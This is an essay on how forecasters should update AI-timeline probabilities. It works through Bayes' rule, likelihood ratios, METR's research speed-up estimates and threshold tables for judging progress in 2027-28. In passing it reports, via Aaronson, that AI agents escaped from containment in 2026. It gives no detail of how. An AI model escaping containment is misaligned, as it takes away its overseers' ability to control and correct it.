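Suppose a forecaster gives accelerated progress a 45% chance and is 90% sure that AI will win a medal. If a medal would raise the 45% to 47%, its absence would have to lower it to 27%, because the two possible revised forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, must average 45%. A forecaster who plans to raise the forecast sharply after a success must also plan to lower it enough after a failure to preserve that average.

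In December 2024, Yudkowsky told readers to imagine how they would feel if AI had just proved the Riemann hypothesis. He said they could react in advance because the news would predictably come. Zvi added then that the reaction should fade a little whenever the expected date moved further away, and that some of it should be left for the day itself. Zvi's own reaction in November was small. Most forecasters should have reacted more strongly, because the typical Metaculus forecast was still around 2035 a week before the proof.

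### Moving the threshold

Some forecasters make the opposite mistake and decide after each AI success that the achievement never mattered. Aaronson recalls that twenty years ago even conservative computer scientists would have named two events as serious warnings: AI agents escaping from containment, and AI solving a Clay Millennium problem. Both happened in 2026. Aaronson calls it a "shell game" when people who once denied that AI would do something say that nobody ever denied it, and then name something else it has not done yet. His test is to imagine reading the news of 2026 in 2006 and ask whether it would have seemed like the start of something transformative.

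In Bayes' rule, the shell game means changing a likelihood after seeing the evidence. A forecaster who said in 2025 that a Millennium Prize problem had a 1% chance of being solved if AI progress was about to stall has to use that 1% in 2026. If the forecaster raises it to 50% once the solution appears, the solution no longer counts as evidence against a stall.

A strict threshold is fair if the forecaster set it beforehand. Metaculus fixed its strict rules in 2024, so its Millennium question can fairly stay unresolved after September 2026. Ambiguous wording causes more trouble. In January, Ajeya Cotra predicted that AI would probably not write a paper fit for a top mathematics journal in 2026, but left unclear how much the exposition counted. Cotra had mostly been thinking about the mathematics and counted the prediction as "beaten in spirit", which is the right way to settle such a case.

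Aaronson's test is limited, though, because people in 2006 probably assumed that a system able to solve a Millennium problem could also do most other mental work. The abilities of 2026 systems are much more uneven, so the solution implies less about office work, for example, than people then would have expected. A forecaster may revise the old assumption, but should then also place less trust in other forecasts that rely on it, including reassuring ones.

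### Whether distant forecasts should move as much

By August 2026, Cotra's short-term milestones for the year were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had expected. On Planned Obsolescence, she declined to apply the same speedup to the most extreme milestones, such as AI that could run almost all AI research without people. Applied mechanically, it would turn a ten-year forecast from January 2026 into one of about seven years. She had chosen the short-term tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and such tasks are also easier for AI. People whose views she respects had also told her that her January forecasts were somewhat too bullish.

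Faster progress on one requirement need not change the forecast date. Suppose fully automated AI research requires both routine engineering, which a forecaster expects in three years, and good judgement about which experiments to run, which the forecaster expects in six. The milestone needs both, so the forecast is six years. If engineering progresses 40% faster, it arrives in about 2.1 years, but the forecast for the milestone stays at six years, and only evidence that good judgement will arrive sooner would shorten it.

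The case for a larger revision is that faster engineering may speed up everything else, including whatever provides the judgement. This argument became much stronger in November, when METR found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in pace. thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* reports that Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project had given an acceleration of this size only about a 4% chance. His colleague Eli Lifland moved the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher, a system able to take over AI research, from about 2030 to 2027. In the summer, the group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had reported hardly any change. The group's forecasters now give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, if nobody deliberately slows development.

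The next table shows why self-reinforcing progress matters so much to a distant date. It assumes, for illustration, a milestone that is six years away at the old pace, and uses METR's low, central and high estimates of the current speed-up. If the pace starts at k times the old one and doubles every year, the progress after T years equals k × (2ᵀ − 1) / ln 2 years of progress at the old pace.

| Current speed-up | Time needed if the pace stays there | Time needed if the pace also doubles every year |
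|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 4.6 years | 2.1 years |
| 1.9 times | 3.2 years | 1.7 years |
| 3 times | 2.0 years | 1.3 years |

The central estimate of the waiting time halves if we assume that progress will accelerate. METR measured the current pace, so its result is much better evidence about the middle column than about the last one. Naam's comparison of benchmarks with research inside companies is a reason to doubt the last column, because the tasks that agents complete reliably inside companies have grown longer only slowly. METR's report still justifies a bigger change to forecasts about AI research than the mathematical proofs do, because it measures the pace of general progress at a leading laboratory.

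thezvi agrees with the direction of the revisions but puts a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in that year as the expected case. thezvi also objects that many of these revisions came late. Six weeks before METR's report, the safety document for Claude Opus 5.5 had already put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, as thezvi notes. Somebody who had taken that figure seriously only needed to go from 1.5 to 1.9.

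A forecaster can check whether a revision is reasonable by working out the likelihood ratio it implies. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, raised his estimate of the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 from 50% to 65% as the November results came out, according to Inc. Russia. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* explains that he means an agent that can handle the mental tasks most people typically perform. The table also includes a betting market on P versus NP, at the price Zvi reports, and an earlier forecast by Lifland of 25% by the end of 2027, which is assumed for illustration.

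| Forecast | Before | After | Implied likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg: minimal AGI before 2028 | 50% | 65% | 1.9 |
| Lifland: Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027 | 25% (illustrative) | 50% | 3 |
| Market: P versus NP settled before 2028 | 5% | Just over 50% | 19 |

Lifland's three-year change needs evidence no stronger than the Navier–Stokes solution in the first example. The market's jump is much harder to defend, because the Riemann proof would have to be 19 times as likely if somebody settles P versus NP before 2028 as if nobody does. Zvi calls the jump an overreaction but thinks the earlier price of 5% was too low. From a more sensible starting price of 15%, the ratio would be just under 6.

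Forecasts that keep swinging back and forth are another warning sign. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* describes how Rob Wiblin recorded a video on why experts' timelines had become longer, and how opinion reversed before he published it. A calibrated forecaster cannot predict the direction of the next revision, so the squares of all the changes until the question resolves should add up, on average, to p(1 − p), where p is the first forecast. For a first forecast of 50%, that total is 0.25. Each 20-point swing adds 0.04, so a forecaster who makes one every few months reaches the expected total after about six. One such run could be bad luck, but the same pattern across many questions is a sign of overreaction.

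### Signs to watch from the end of 2026

Several of Cotra's January forecasts resolve on 31 December 2026. The medians were 24 hours for METR's 50% time horizon, 169 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (the best model then scored 154), and $110 billion in combined annualised revenue for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The revenue result will add little information, because two of the three companies had already passed $100 billion in July. The index result will be more useful, because a best score far below 169 would suggest that the year's gains in mathematics were narrower than they looked.

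The table lists measures for 2027 and 2028. The thresholds are illustrative, but writing them down now prevents anyone from moving them later. A result between a measure's two thresholds would leave the forecast roughly unchanged.

| Domain and latest value | Date to judge | Favours a stall | Favours continued progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| General capability: Epoch's index rose about 15.5 points a year up to January 2026 | End of 2027 | Up less than 4 points in 2027 | Up 12 points or more |
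| Software: METR's horizon doubles about every four months | End of 2027 | Less than one doubling in 2027 | At least 3.3 times as long |
| AI research: OpenAI's agents complete 35% of tasks lasting four to eight hours | October 2027 | Below 45% | Above 70% |
| Mathematics: referees find the citations adequate in 4 of GPT-6 Astra's 10 First Proof solutions | End of 2027 | Best model at 5 or fewer | 8 or more |
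| Laboratory science: GPT-5.4 predicts whether a new result will occur 49% of the time | End of 2027 | Best model below 57%, the score for always answering "no" | Above 70% |
| Engineering: best GDPx score is 19.3% | November 2027 | Below 25% | Above 45% |
| Industry: 37% of companies report an effect on profit | August 2028 | 40% or less | 55% or more |

For software, progress counts as continuing if the horizon grows at least as fast as its older pace of doubling every seven months, or 3.3 times in a year. Growth between 3.3 and eight times would be slower than in 2026 but would not be a stall. It would also support the prediction in *METR Time Horizons* of a return to a slower pace.

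OpenAI's figure is among the most useful because the tasks come from real research. The odds of success on the longer tasks rose 3.6-fold between March and October 2026, and at that pace the success rate would be about 83% in October 2027. Suppose a forecaster gives a stall beginning in 2027 a 10% chance, and thinks a success rate below 45% is 70% probable in a stall and 10% probable otherwise. Seeing such a rate would raise the forecaster's probability of a stall from 10% to 44%. The comparison is valid only if the tasks and the standard of success stay the same.

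Comparing the software and research rows also tests Naam's argument that benchmarks are becoming less representative of real work. If METR's horizon doubles three times in 2027 while OpenAI's agents stay below 45%, progress on well-specified tasks has most likely stopped carrying over to research. Further benchmark gains would then be weaker evidence about a firm's own work.

In laboratory science, a count of confirmed discoveries could supplement the forecasting test. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that experiments had still confirmed few AI discoveries, and reported that Google's AI Co-Scientist had passed experimental tests in three areas of biomedicine. If the 2028 edition still finds few, that would be evidence for an applied stall. The share of papers that involve AI is a weaker sign. LEAP's experts expect it to rise from 3% in 2022 to about 30% in 2030 across physics,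 materials science and medicine, but scientists could produce that rise with today's models.

Clear evidence will take longest to arrive in drug development, and the strength of the Phase II evidence will depend on how many drugs have been tested. If nine of the first 20 advance, the result favours a true success rate of 45% over the usual 29% by only about 3 to 1, compared with about 10 to 1 if 18 of 40 advance.
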